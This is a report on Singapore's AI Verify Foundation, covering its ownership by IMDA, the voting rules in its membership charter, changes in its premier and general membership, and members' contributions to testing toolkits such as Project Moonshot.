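# The AI Verify Foundation: legal form, membership, governance and funding

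## How and why IMDA set up the foundation in 2023

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that develops open-source software for testing AI systems and, more recently, has begun to accredit firms that do such testing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the foundation in June 2023 and owns it. Technology companies, banks and other organisations join either as premier members, a small group that helps to steer the foundation, or as general members, a much larger group. Industry bodies such as the Linux Foundation have similar membership tiers, but no state agency owns them.

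IMDA is a statutory board, a public body created by an Act of Parliament that works outside the ministries but answers to a minister. Its founding law, Singapore Statutes Online's *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* (2016), took effect on 1 October 2016. The law requires IMDA to promote the information, communications and media industry and to regulate telecommunications and media services, and it allows the minister to give IMDA directions, according to the extracts in Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*. IMDA's annual report for 2023/24, *Architecting Singapore’s Digital Future*, lists its three roles as economic developer, regulator and "social leveller", which means that it tries to bring everyone online. So the foundation's owner has an interest in the growth of the foundation's member companies and also regulates part of their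 industry.

The foundation takes its name from AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, released a trial version in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", with just enough features for early users to try it and comment. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), reports that ten organisations, including Google and Microsoft, had already done so. The framework covers eleven principles, from transparency to human oversight. The software runs technical tests on the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. The company also goes through process checks for all eleven principles, covering how it builds and manages the system. The toolkit then generates a report that the company can show to customers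 or partners. AI Verify sets no ethical standards, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. In June 2023 IMDA published the code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it and build on it.

### The reasons IMDA gave

At the time of the launch, the toolkit could test common supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples to sort items or predict a number, on most tables of data and sets of images. It could not test chatbots. ChatGPT had come out six months after the toolkit's trial version, and companies were already building products on models of that kind. In its launch release, which survives in full as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), IMDA tasked the foundation with bringing in outside experts to extend AI Verify to generative AI as the science of testing developed.

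The release similarly described AI testing as growing but "still nascent", and said IMDA wanted to "crowd in" the best expertise from industry and research. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* is blunter: "We cannot develop AI testing alone." Josephine Teo, the minister who announced the launch, said in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2023) that "the government cannot do it alone", but she was talking about using AI for the public good in general. About the foundation, she argued more narrowly that developers, vendors and researchers could all use AI Verify and contribute to it, and that their expertise would lead to better testing tools.

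There was also a regulatory reason. On the same day, IMDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, written jointly with Aicadium, one of the new premier members. The fact sheet on the paper said that Singapore did not then intend to pass a general AI law. It argued that technical tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can work, and that most were still being developed. On that view, an organisation that builds tests helps prepare for regulation, whether or not Singapore later introduces it. Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who spoke at the launch conference, also saw a need for guidance on how to verify and validate models (Chia, 2023, *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, Straits Times).

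These are good reasons to seek outside help, but they do not quite explain why IMDA needed a separate company. An agency can publish code and accept contributions without one. The nearest thing to an answer is in the mission, where the word "neutral" appears. Competing firms may find it easier to contribute to a body they have joined than to a government department's software project, though that is an inference and IMDA did not spell it out. The launch release gave the foundation three tasks:

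- build a community that uses and improves AI testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices;
- provide a neutral platform for working together and exchanging ideas on the testing and governance of AI;
- develop a network of advocates and spread the practice of AI testing through education and outreach.

The current version, in AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*, is nearly identical but adds "marketing" to education and outreach in the third task. Neither version mentions accrediting testers, which the foundation took up later. Given who owns the platform, neutrality is more believable between companies than between the companies and the state.

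### A company without shares

In the same description, the foundation calls itself not-for-profit and "a wholly owned subsidiary" of IMDA. But it appears to be a company limited by guarantee, a type of company that has no shares to own.

In an ordinary company, investors buy shares and lose what they put in if the business fails. In a company limited by guarantee, members don't buy shares. Each member instead promises to contribute up to a fixed amount towards the company's debts if it is wound up. The company's constitution (its founding rules) states the amount. If the guarantee were S$100 and the company was wound up owing S$1 million, the member would owe S$100, and the creditors would bear whatever the company's own assets did not cover. One member is enough to form such a company, according to a government answer page, MCCY's *What is a Company Limited by Guarantee (CLG)?*.

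Ownership must therefore depend on membership rather than shares. Singapore Statutes Online's *Companies Act 1967* (1967) defines a corporation as a wholly owned subsidiary of another if its only members are the parent, the parent's nominees, and the parent's other wholly owned subsidiaries or their nominees. On that definition, the foundation's statement means that IMDA, directly or through such nominees or subsidiaries, is the company's only member in the legal sense.

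Google and Microsoft cannot be constitutional members of the foundation in their own right, because a single outside member would end its "wholly owned" status. Their membership must be contractual, on terms the foundation sets in its membership charter and agreements. A sole constitutional member also ordinarily appoints and removes the directors, unless the constitution gives that power to someone else. The Act's broader definition of a subsidiary is based on this kind of control, and covers a company whose parent controls the make-up of its board or more than half of the votes.

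IMDA may not count as a "corporation" under the Act, whose definition excludes any Singapore body that a minister has declared, by notice in the Gazette, to be a public authority or an agency of the Government. If a minister has made such a declaration about IMDA, the statutory definition does not strictly cover it, and the foundation is using "wholly owned subsidiary" in its everyday sense. The practical meaning would probably be the same, but only the foundation's constitution and register of members could confirm that.

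"Not-for-profit" means less than it may seem to. The Companies Act defines a company limited by guarantee only by its members' liability, and that definition does not mention profit. The form is associated with non-profit work because of how people use it. The company registrar, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), describes it in *Determining the company type* as a vehicle for non-profit activities "of national or public interest". The company has no shares, so it has no shareholders to collect dividends. But a not-for-profit company can charge fees, pay staff and end a year with a surplus. It is not automatically a charity, which in Singapore requires separate registration. The label also does not make it independent of government or stop its members from gaining commercially from its work. Any firm rule on what the foundation may do with a surplus, or with its assets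 if it closes, would be in its constitution.

The foundation's public description of itself lacks several basic documents, including the constitution, and gives no registration number or list of directors. According to *AI VERIFY FOUNDATION LTD*, a profile on the third-party business-scoring site Scam.SG, the foundation was registered on 31 May 2023 under the number 202321298D. The profile lists it as a public company limited by guarantee, with software development as its main activity and eight officers.

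The public pages of ACRA, IMDA and the foundation do not confirm those details, but they are plausible. The date is one week before the launch, and the registered address, at Mapletree Business City, is that of IMDA's headquarters. The eight officers are not necessarily all directors, because the Companies Act also counts the company secretary and people employed in an executive capacity as officers. Knowing their names, and whether any of them work for IMDA, would make it much clearer who runs the company from day to day. An official extract from ACRA's register would be the place to check.

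### The launch and the first premier members

Teo announced the foundation on 7 June 2023 at an AI conference within Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology event that IMDA helps to organise. It began with seven premier members (Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce) and several dozen general members. According to the release, the premier members would set AI Verify's strategic directions and development roadmap. They do so through a Governing Committee, on which each has one voting representative.

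IMDA's annex *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* collects statements from the six companies. None commits its company to a sum of money, a number of engineers or a piece of code, though some come closer than others. These are launch-day endorsements, so it would be unfair to expect contracts.

Aicadium, which sells computer-vision systems to industry for uses such as inspecting equipment and checking workplace safety, made the most specific statement. Its vice president for business development, Liu Feng-Yuan, said it was committed to developing rigorous technical audits of algorithms and "third party AI test lab capabilities". This work would contribute to the foundation's subject and could also become a line of business for Aicadium. The company and IMDA had just written a discussion paper that listed third-party assurance and evaluation among the things a trusted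 market for generative AI would need.

IBM sells software, computing and consulting to large organisations. Colin Tan, its general manager in Singapore, said that IBM "fully supports this framework in our AI governance platform". This is the only statement that describes AI Verify as already part of a product a member sells. Red Hat supports open-source software for companies. Guna Chellappan, who runs its Singapore office, said Red Hat could help the adoption of transparent testing frameworks by fostering open-source and community-driven technology.

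Salesforce, which makes software for managing sales and customer relations, came closest to describing what members in general would do. Kathy Baxter, its principal architect for ethical AI practice, wrote that the open-source set-up would let leaders in responsible AI "contribute resources and share learnings". Chia reported that she also argued at the conference that the foundation would involve more people in deciding on principles for AI, so that it would not be "the same handful of individuals" each time. The general membership might support that claim, but the top tier is weaker evidence for it, since it consists of five technology companies, an agency and an AI firm backed by a state investor.

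Google and Microsoft, the two largest companies, promised the least. Michaela Browning, Google's head of government affairs for Asia-Pacific, said the company was proud to support the foundation's mission. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was the most senior company representative to comment. He praised the Singapore government's leadership and the usefulness of the toolkit but did not say what Microsoft would contribute. Both companies had helped with AI Verify during its development, so the brevity of their statements may not mean much.

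IMDA, the seventh premier member, has no statement in the annex. It created AI Verify and owns the company that now develops it. A vote on the Governing Committee is the main formal influence that membership gives other premier members, such as Google and Salesforce. IMDA has this vote in addition to whatever powers it has as the company's owner.

Aicadium also had ties to the Singapore state. Temasek, the state's investment company, founded it in August 2021, according to the company's announcement in BigDATAwire, *Launch of Aicadium* (2021), and the launch release describes it as "Temasek's AI Centre of Excellence". Temasek's deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, sat on the government's advisory council on the ethical use of AI, which had guided the development of AI Verify. Russell Tham, named as IMDA's chairman in its 2023/24 annual report, was also Temasek's head of emerging technologies.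 These ties don't show that IMDA could tell Aicadium how to vote, and an investment company has its own commercial aims. But organisations that the Singapore state owned or controlled held two of the seven founding seats. Two more belonged to a single American group, since IBM had bought Red Hat in 2019, so the seven premier members had five ultimate owners.

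## What the charter lets members decide

An organisation can join the AI Verify Foundation as a premier or a general member. The foundation's membership charter is a short set of rules on who may join, who votes and what they vote on, so it determines how much influence a premier member's vote has. Each member's benefits and duties are in a separate membership agreement with the foundation, but the charter prevails if the two conflict.

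General members cannot vote or help choose who can. Their staff can attend the Governing Committee only as guests or observers, or as non-voting representatives if the chair appoints them. Premier members can amend the charter, which overrides the agreements, so in principle they could change general members' terms without asking them.

The charter is undated. Its rules on amendments and on a future technical committee had the same wording in an August 2025 copy of the AI Verify Foundation's page as in August 2026. Weak evidence suggests that the charter dates from between June 2023 and May 2024. Its mission statement includes the word "marketing", which the June 2023 launch release lacked, and its licence rules mention the AI Verify toolkit but not Project Moonshot, the foundation's toolkit for testing applications built on large language models, which came out in May 2024. However, the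 foundation could also have drafted the charter before the launch or left Moonshot out on purpose.

### Who sits on the Governing Committee

Each premier member appoints one representative. These representatives elect a chair, and the chair may appoint other people to the committee. Only the premier members' representatives vote, not observers, guests, the foundation's staff or the chair's appointees.

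The charter does not limit how many people the chair may appoint, set a term of office for the chair or provide a procedure for removing the chair. It also does not require the chair to be one of the premier members' representatives. A chair from outside that group would have only a casting vote to break ties, while a chair who is also a representative would have an ordinary vote as well, and could vote for a proposal and then break the tie in its favour.

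There is also no rule on related companies, so IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat each have a vote.

Committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise, and it may also hold open meetings. General members therefore have no right to know how the committee reached a decision or how IMDA voted.

### Voting with seven members and with nine

The charter's stated goal is to work by consensus. If that fails, each premier member's representative has one vote, and a simple majority decides. A meeting needs a quorum of two-thirds of these representatives to decide anything. Changing the charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all premier members' representatives, not just those attending.

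The foundation began with seven premier members and now has nine. Two-thirds of seven, rounded up, is five people, and two-thirds of nine is six.

| | Seven premier members | Nine premier members |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Votes that carry a decision at bare quorum | 3 | 4 |
| Votes that carry a decision with everyone present | 4 | 5 |
| Votes needed to amend the charter | 5 | 6 |
| Absences that prevent a quorum | 3 | 4 |

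These figures assume that everyone present votes for or against. The charter has no rule on abstentions, so it is unclear whether "a majority" means most of the people present or most of the votes cast.

The casting vote matters more with nine members than the table shows. If six attend and split three to three, the chair decides, so three of the nine organisations can carry a decision if the chair votes with them. With seven members and just the quorum of five present, a tie could happen only if someone abstained.

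Votes by email or other electronic means follow a different, badly drafted rule. They need a majority of "all Governing Committee representatives", but the charter also uses "representatives" for the chair's appointees, who cannot vote. Suppose a committee has nine premier members and three appointees. An electronic decision needs five votes if the rule counts only voting representatives, and seven if it counts all twelve. With nine appointees, the second reading would require ten votes when only nine people can vote. The first reading is surely the intended one, but a chair who wanted to block electronic votes could argue for the second.

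According to the AI Verify Foundation, the committee's nine members are AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Seven of them are American technology companies. Those seven could form a quorum, win any vote and amend the charter even if IMDA and Resaro, an AI-testing firm, were both absent. The five American companies among the founding members would have been just enough to do the same. IMDA has no veto on the committee, and the charter reserves no committee decisions for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, however, so there is no reason to expect them to vote as a bloc.

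Even the rule on amendments is ambiguous. The charter "may be amended with approval of" two-thirds of the representatives, which could mean either that their approval is enough to change it or that the foundation needs their approval to make its own changes. Under the second reading, premier members could block an amendment but not force one through.

### What the votes are about

A majority is worth only as much as the matters it can decide. The charter gives the committee five responsibilities:

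- guidance on the foundation's strategic direction;
- guidance on developing the product roadmap, and setting the roadmap's direction;
- promoting the foundation's visibility, which includes developing and marketing its community;
- guidance on matters of contractual membership;
- voting on matters related to the first four that come before the committee.

The word "guidance" appears three times. It normally means advice, which the people running a company can reject, and no clause in the charter obliges the foundation to follow it. The committee's role in membership is therefore also advisory, and it has no stated power to admit or expel members.

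The exception is the roadmap, where the committee itself does the "setting" of direction. This is the strongest power over the foundation's work that the charter gives to premier members, but setting a direction does not include setting a budget, a schedule or a list of features. For example, the committee could decide that the software should move towards testing AI agents but have no say in how many engineers work on it.

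Under the launch-day wording, which also appears in IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, premier members "set" both the strategic directions and the roadmap, a larger role than the charter gives them. A newswire version of the launch release used "guide" for both. The charter's wording is more careful than either, and it is the better evidence because the charter prevails over the agreements if they conflict.

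The word "product" may also now limit what members decide. The foundation runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with specialist firms that test it. The sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That month the foundation also gained the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). Neither programme is a software product in the ordinary sense. If the roadmap covers only software, premier members set the direction of the toolkits but only advise on the newer programmes. The charter doesn't require the committee's approval for either programme, though the committee may have discussed both at length.

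The charter also provides for a Technical Committee, which the Governing Committee is to form "at an appropriate time". Open-source projects often use such a committee to decide which code to accept and how the parts of a program should fit together. More than three years after the launch, the charter still described it as a future body, and there is no public sign that it exists. Members therefore have no committee of their own for technical decisions that are more specific than the roadmap but broader than daily decisions about code.

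The licence rules give members some protection that doesn't depend on votes. All new code is contributed and distributed under Apache 2.0, the open-source licence that IMDA chose for AI Verify in 2023. Contributors must add a Developer Certificate of Origin, a signed statement that they have the right to submit the code. The process must also bind contributors from outside the membership, and their employers, to the licence. This guards against engineers contributing code that turns out to belong to their employer. The toolkit's technical documentation is under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows reuse with credit.

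A member alone owns the intellectual property in what it builds with the foundation's code, along with any liabilities. IBM, for example, can build AI Verify into a commercial product without handing its own additions to IMDA. A company that loses a vote on the roadmap can also copy the code and develop it in another direction. It would have to give its version a different name, because the Apache licence does not cover trademarks, and pay its own engineers. General members and companies that have never joined can do the same.

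### What stays with IMDA

Under a footnote to the charter, premier and general members "are not constitutional members of AIVF" and have none of the rights that the Companies Act gives to members of a company limited by guarantee, such as voting at general meetings. The footnote also describes the charter as "guidance" on the foundation's relationship with its industry partners, and refers to the membership agreements for each side's rights and obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the clause that puts the charter above the agreements. A premier member that thought the foundation had ignored a vote on the roadmap would probably have to rely on its membership agreement, as a customer or supplier might rely on a contract, rather than on company law.

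If IMDA is the only constitutional member, as "wholly owned" suggests, it keeps the powers that matter most in a dispute under the Act. The following is an inference from the general law, and the foundation's unpublished constitution could differ on some points.

IMDA could normally choose the directors by ordinary resolution, a simple majority vote of the company's members in a general meeting, which ACRA describes as the default method. Under Lawplayer's *Companies Act 1967 s 152*, a public company may also remove a director by ordinary resolution "despite anything in its constitution" or in its agreement with the director. The foundation appears to be a public company, so IMDA could vote out a director nominated by Google or Microsoft even if the constitution let them nominate one, though there is no sign that it does.

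IMDA would control the budget less directly. The directors manage the company's business, or supervise the people who do, and may use all its powers except those that the Act or the constitution reserves for a general meeting, according to Lawplayer's *Companies Act 1967 s 157A*. The directors would therefore decide on spending, hiring and contracts, and IMDA would influence those decisions mainly through its choice of directors. The constitution could also require IMDA to approve the annual budget.

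Changing the constitution requires a special resolution, according to Lawplayer's *Companies Act 1967 s 26*. A special resolution needs a three-quarters majority, which a sole member can reach alone. The seven American companies that could together rewrite the charter could not change the constitution.

### Who sets the agenda

The committee votes on matters "placed before" it, but the charter does not specify who places them there. In most organisations, the chair and the chief executive would do so. IMDA officials have held the post of chair and now hold that of chief executive.

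Ong Chen Hui is the most recent publicly named chair. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2024), she spoke as chair at its first anniversary event in May 2024. The foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons* reports that she also signed a memorandum of intent that month with MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. She was an assistant chief executive of IMDA, which still listed her in that job in November 2025, at the head of its business and technology group. In her SUTD profile, *Dr Ong Chen Hui*, she writes that she leads the engineering teams that develop AI Verify.

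No later public page appears to name a chair, so it is uncertain whether she still holds the post. It is also unclear whether she was IMDA's voting representative. If she was, she held both IMDA's ordinary vote and the casting vote.

Under the charter, the premier members' representatives, most of whom came from companies, would have elected her. They may well have thought it sensible to choose the person whose engineers wrote the software. But as a result, the official in charge of building the product also chaired the committee that set its direction.

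Her announcements at the anniversary event give some idea of where the agenda came from. She announced a mapping of AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. She also announced a plan with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, to merge AI Verify with Veritas, a testing toolkit for finance. And she promised that the foundation would be "engaging members more actively to flesh out policy and tech products" under Singapore's governance framework for generative AI. Members may have asked for all of this, and companies that sell in many countries have good reason to want the ISO mapping. But IMDA had drafted the framework with the foundation, and she promised to involve members in filling it out.

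The executive director's post has moved closer to the state. Shameek Kundu, who held it earlier, came from industry, where he had been chief data officer of the bank Standard Chartered and then helped build TruEra, an American start-up that made software for testing AI. He had also served on the Singapore government's advisory council on data and AI ethics. His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Shameek Kundu*, lists him under "Government", apparently because of who owns the foundation, and mentions no post at IMDA.

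Asia Tech x Singapore's *Shameek Kundu*, from the speaker list for a summit on 28 and 29 May 2025, still lists Kundu as executive director. Lee Wan Sie held the post by 19 November that year, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), which lists her with that title. She still held it in May 2026, when *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reported on her remarks at a Singapore summit.

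Lee is also IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety. She heads policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute too, where she sets research priorities, according to OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*. Holding these roles together must make coordination easier. The foundation's November 2025 meeting, for example, included a preview of IMDA's coming guidance on AI agents. But it also means that the foundation's top executive works for IMDA even when IMDA and the foundation's members want different things.

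### Steered by industry, or advised by it?

The foundation could be seen as either an industry body that a government agency owns or a government body that takes advice from industry.

The charter supports the first reading more than the foundation's ownership would suggest. IMDA has one vote in nine, so companies can outvote it on the roadmap, elect a chair from their own ranks and perhaps rewrite the charter over its objection. If IMDA had wanted only an advisory panel, it would not have needed to write rules on quorums and casting votes. Members can also gain influence by working on the software. Resaro reports that it contributed new testing algorithms to the AI Verify toolkit and helped shape Moonshot as a design partner, which may have affected the software more than any vote.

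The second reading fits better when a decision requires money or staff. If the seven American companies voted to focus the toolkit on testing AI agents, while IMDA wanted more tests for banks, the companies would win under the charter and the roadmap would prioritise agents. But the directors, whom IMDA can remove, would decide how much to spend on the work. The executive director, an IMDA official, would run the project, and many of the engineers might also come from IMDA. The companies could send their own engineers or develop the code elsewhere, but they could not make the foundation fund the work.

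Judging by the written rules and job titles, premier members have real influence over the direction of the software, but the foundation as a whole looks more like a state body with an unusually formal system for taking industry's advice. If the committee has ever outvoted IMDA and the foundation then did as the companies wished, that would be strong evidence that companies have more control than the rules suggest, but the confidentiality rule would keep such a vote out of public view.

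## How the membership changed and what members contribute, 2023 to 2026

The AI Verify Foundation's membership has grown about fivefold since June 2023. Nearly all the new members are general members, who have no vote, while the premier tier has grown from seven members to nine. Information about who has joined is much easier to find than information about what they have done since.

### Counting the members

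The number of general members at launch is uncertain. The copy of the launch release on Microsoft's site gives "more than 50 general members", but Human Resources Online, a trade publication that covered the launch, and IMDA's own web page on AI both give more than 60. A year later, according to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, put the launch membership at 60 without separating the tiers. The lower figure fits his total better, because more than 50 general members plus seven premier members makes at least 58. The higher figure may include organisations that joined at the last minute, or it may be a total mislabelled as the number of general members.

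IMDA's later figures probably cover both tiers. In *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024), dated 31 May, IMDA announced that the foundation had doubled its membership to over 120, and mentioned two new premier members in the same sentence. IMDA gave a figure of over 140 in its 2023/24 annual report, although that financial year ended in March 2024, two months before the lower figure was announced. IMDA must have written the report after the Project Moonshot toolkit came out at the end of May, because the chairman's message describes it as already available. The membership figure is probably just as recent.

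IMDA's next annual report, for 2024/25, puts the membership at 200 and describes it as having "tripled" in a year. But 200 is only about 43% more than the 140 in the previous report, and about 67% more than the 120 of May 2024. The membership had slightly more than tripled since the launch, when it was 60, but that was almost two years earlier.

IMDA does not seem to have published a membership total for 2026. The AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* collects short statements by general members on why they joined. It had about 260 statements in late August 2026, and by 5 December the foundation had added more than 30, bringing the total to around 290. Adding the nine premier members gives an estimate of about 300 members.

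This figure is rough because some members may never have sent in a statement, and the foundation may have kept statements from organisations that left. The August page also included one statement twice, and nearly identical statements under the names Fairly AI and Asenion, which appear to be the old and new names of one company.

| Date | Members | Tier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | more than 50 | general | Microsoft |
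| June 2023 | more than 60 | general | Human Resources Online |
| May 2024 | over 120 | probably both | IMDA |
| 2023/24 annual report | over 140 | probably both | IMDA |
| 2024/25 annual report | 200 | probably both | IMDA |
| August 2026 | about 260 | general (count of statements) | AI Verify Foundation |
| December 2026 | about 290 | general (count of statements) | AI Verify Foundation |

At the launch there were about eight general members for every premier member. There are now about 32.

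### Changes in the premier tier

AWS and Dell had joined the seven original premier members by the AI Verify Foundation's first anniversary in May 2024, bringing the total to nine. There were also nine in November 2026, but Resaro had joined and Temasek's Aicadium had left. The foundation's current list is AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce.

The foundation does not appear to have announced either change, so both can be dated only from indirect evidence. Miguel Fernandes, a partner at Resaro, spoke at the anniversary event, but the foundation's account of it names only AWS and Dell as new premier members. An undated article by Resaro calls the firm a premier member and quotes Shameek Kundu as the foundation's executive director. Lee Wan Sie had taken over that job by 19 November 2025. Resaro therefore became a premier member before then, and probably after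 May 2024.

Aicadium's move from premier to general member is harder to date. The AI Verify Foundation still listed Aicadium as a premier member in December 2024, but that list is poor evidence of who was in the tier at the time, because it left out AWS and Dell more than six months after they had joined. By late August 2026 Aicadium appeared among the general members, with the same statement that IMDA had published at the launch, except that "premier member" had been changed to "member".

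The reason Aicadium moved down is unknown, and so is whether it has any connection with Resaro. The main reason to suspect one is that Resaro sells roughly the kind of third-party testing that Aicadium planned at the launch. Aicadium may have handed that work and its seat to Resaro, or it may have dropped the idea and lost interest in the committee, leaving room for a specialist testing firm. IMDA describes Resaro as an "independent, third-party AI assurance provider" with headquarters in Singapore and Europe, which does not suggest a link. The two companies' shareholder records could show whether one exists.

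Resaro also calls itself a "founding" member, though it was not one of the seven founding premier members. It may have been among the first general members, it may regard itself as Aicadium's successor, or the word may just be marketing.

With Aicadium gone, IMDA holds the only remaining committee seat linked to the Singapore state, unless Resaro has state investors.

Some members have also had colleagues on the board of IMDA, which owns the foundation. The 2023/24 board included Wu Choy Peng, a director at AWS in Singapore, and executives of ST Engineering, Prudential Singapore and the government's technology agency, GovTech. AWS became a premier member at about that time, and the other three organisations are in the general tier. A colleague on IMDA's board could be worth more to a member than a seat on the Governing Committee. But agencies often recruit board members from the industries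 they deal with, and the overlap does not show that any of the four had a say in the foundation's affairs.

### Who joins, and why

The general members' statements are advertisements that the members wrote and the foundation published, so they are better evidence of why organisations join than of what they do afterwards.

Many members sell AI testing, security or governance services. They include start-ups such as Credo AI, Holistic AI and QuantPi, long-established inspection and certification firms such as Bureau Veritas, SGS, TÜV SÜD and DNV, and the accounting firms EY, KPMG and PwC. These firms will all gain customers if companies come to expect independent tests of AI systems. Some members are open about their commercial interest. Protum, which certifies AI agents, wrote that its services make AI Verify's principles "commercially actionable". Tictag, a Singapore company that prepares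 training data, expects AI Verify's reputation to "be important to rely on as we expand overseas".

Another large group of members uses AI in ordinary business, including the banks DBS, OCBC, UOB and JPMorganChase, as well as Singapore Airlines, the supermarket company FairPrice Group and the operator of Singapore's wildlife parks. These members mostly write about customers' trust and learning from others. BHP, the mining company, joined in the second half of 2026 and offered the perspective of a "safety-critical organisation", where a faulty system can injure people.

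Some members appear to have joined mainly to be heard on policy. BGA, which advises companies on dealing with governments, described the foundation as a chance for companies to shape how "AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed". Four music-industry organisations, including the trade body IFPI and Warner Music Singapore, have also joined. Music Rights (Singapore), which collects royalties for producers, used its statement to argue that anyone who uses copyrighted works should need full authorisation from the rights holders, and didn't mention testing.

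Fewer members develop large AI models, but their membership is the best evidence for the foundation's claim to be a neutral platform. OpenAI and Meta are general members, as are Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and SenseTime from China and Cohere from Canada. In mid-November 2026, the foundation's home page listed Kimi, the AI assistant of the Chinese company Moonshot AI (no relation to Project Moonshot), as one of six new members (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*). Few industry bodies have both American and Chinese model developers as members. However, all the Chinese companies are in the non-voting tier, and American companies hold seven of the nine votes.

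The most recent members differ from earlier ones. Of 33 organisations whose statements first appeared between late August and early December 2026, at least 11 wrote about AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Several are small firms that record or restrict what agents do. One of them, Glyphzero, wrote that it had joined "at IMDA's invitation", so at least some of the growth came from recruitment by IMDA, the agency that owns the foundation.

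### Promises and finished work

Organisations do not have to be members to contribute. The AI Verify Foundation invites developers and researchers in general to add testing algorithms to its toolkit, and an earlier version of the page with this invitation said that "anyone can contribute". Membership figures are therefore a poor guide to how many organisations work on the software.

AWS made one of the most specific promises. Elsie Tan, who ran its public-sector business in Singapore, said at the anniversary event in May 2024 that AWS was "stepping up to contribute AI testing algorithms to the toolkit". At the same event, Dell promised only to "work hand in hand" with other members to make AI safer. Neither AWS nor the foundation appears to have announced which algorithms AWS delivered, if any.

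The history of AI Verify's code on GitHub would be the best place to check, because the charter requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. A series of sign-offs from Amazon addresses would be strong evidence that AWS kept its promise. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since engineers sometimes use personal accounts and IMDA's staff could have added code that AWS sent them.

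Resaro's account of its own work has more support. The firm contributed testing algorithms to version 2.0 of the AI Verify toolkit, and reports that it also simplified the installation and made the software easier to use. It also did alpha testing for Project Moonshot, trying out an early version before the public release. In the same article, Kundu credited Resaro with an "important role in advancing open-source AI testing frameworks". He did not identify specific code, and he was speaking in a partner's publicity, but an executive director would be unlikely to praise work that had not happened. Resaro also benefits from the work, because Moonshot's modular design lets a testing firm plug in its own benchmarks and measurements and then use them on jobs for clients.

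Moonshot also received contributions from more outside organisations than any other project did. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. One of the foundation's sample questions is whether nasi lemak, a Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, is an Indian dish with braised chicken. Local partners can help add questions like this, which a test written in California would probably not include.

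IMDA and the foundation have published different lists of those design partners. IMDA named DataRobot, IBM, Singtel and Temasek in its launch release. The foundation names Thomson Medical, GovTech, DataRobot, Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Alibaba's Damo Academy and MLCommons. Only DataRobot and Singtel are on both lists, and neither includes Resaro, which also calls itself a design partner. The foundation's list combines "design partners and contributors", so an organisation on it might have written code, supplied test questions or commented on a draft. Some partners, such as Singtel and GovTech, are members. MLCommons worked with the foundation under a separate memorandum.

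H2O.ai, an American company that makes machine-learning software, also says it contributed to Moonshot. Its press release, *H2O.ai Collaborates With the AI Verify Foundation*, credits the company's contribution with providing "one of the world's first LLM Evaluation Toolkits", which seems to overstate its share in a project with so many partners. Kundu's more modest description of H2O.ai as "an active member" is probably more accurate.

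Other general members have said they intend to contribute resources that a toolkit for language models could use. Facticity.AI, which makes a fact-checking application, wrote about contributing a multilingual dataset for testing factual accuracy in the region. Walled AI, a safety company, offered safety tools, talks and methods of collecting data on harms and biases.

Members also contribute by using the software and describing their experience. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* includes case studies by Dell and IBM. In a questionnaire, the foundation asks such users which model they tested, which version of the toolkit they used, what difficulties they had, if any, and how long the testing took. This feedback may be as useful to the software's maintainers as new code, although companies have little reason to publish accounts of tests that went badly.

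The merger of AI Verify with Veritas is the clearest example of a promise the foundation kept. Ong Chen Hui announced the merger in May 2024, and according to the foundation it took place in April 2025. The foundation's partner in the merger was the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is neither a company nor a premier member.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025

The foundation's toolkits test models and applications with standard methods. In 2025 it ran a more practical exercise, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, to find out what happens when specialist firms test generative AI applications that organisations actually use. IMDA and the foundation announced the pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. The firms ran their tests in March and April, and IMDA and the foundation presented the results at Asia Tech x Singapore in May.

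The pilot brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that had developed or deployed applications, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Working in pairs, they had to decide what could go wrong in a particular use, choose or build tests for it, run them and interpret the results. This takes more work than running a standard benchmark, because a general accuracy score doesn't show whether, for example, a hospital's system leaves out something a doctor needs to know.

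Changi General Hospital, a public hospital and general member of the foundation, took part in the pilot, as did Changi Airport Group. The airport company wrote in its statement for the foundation that the pilot had helped to validate its internal processes and identify "areas for growth". Guardrails AI, one of the testers, used its Snowglobe platform to simulate realistic conversations with the applications of several Singapore organisations. It reported that the simulations showed which parts of each application worked and made it possible to measure the risks. Unlike most of the members' statements, these accounts describe finished work, but the participants wrote them and gave no figures.

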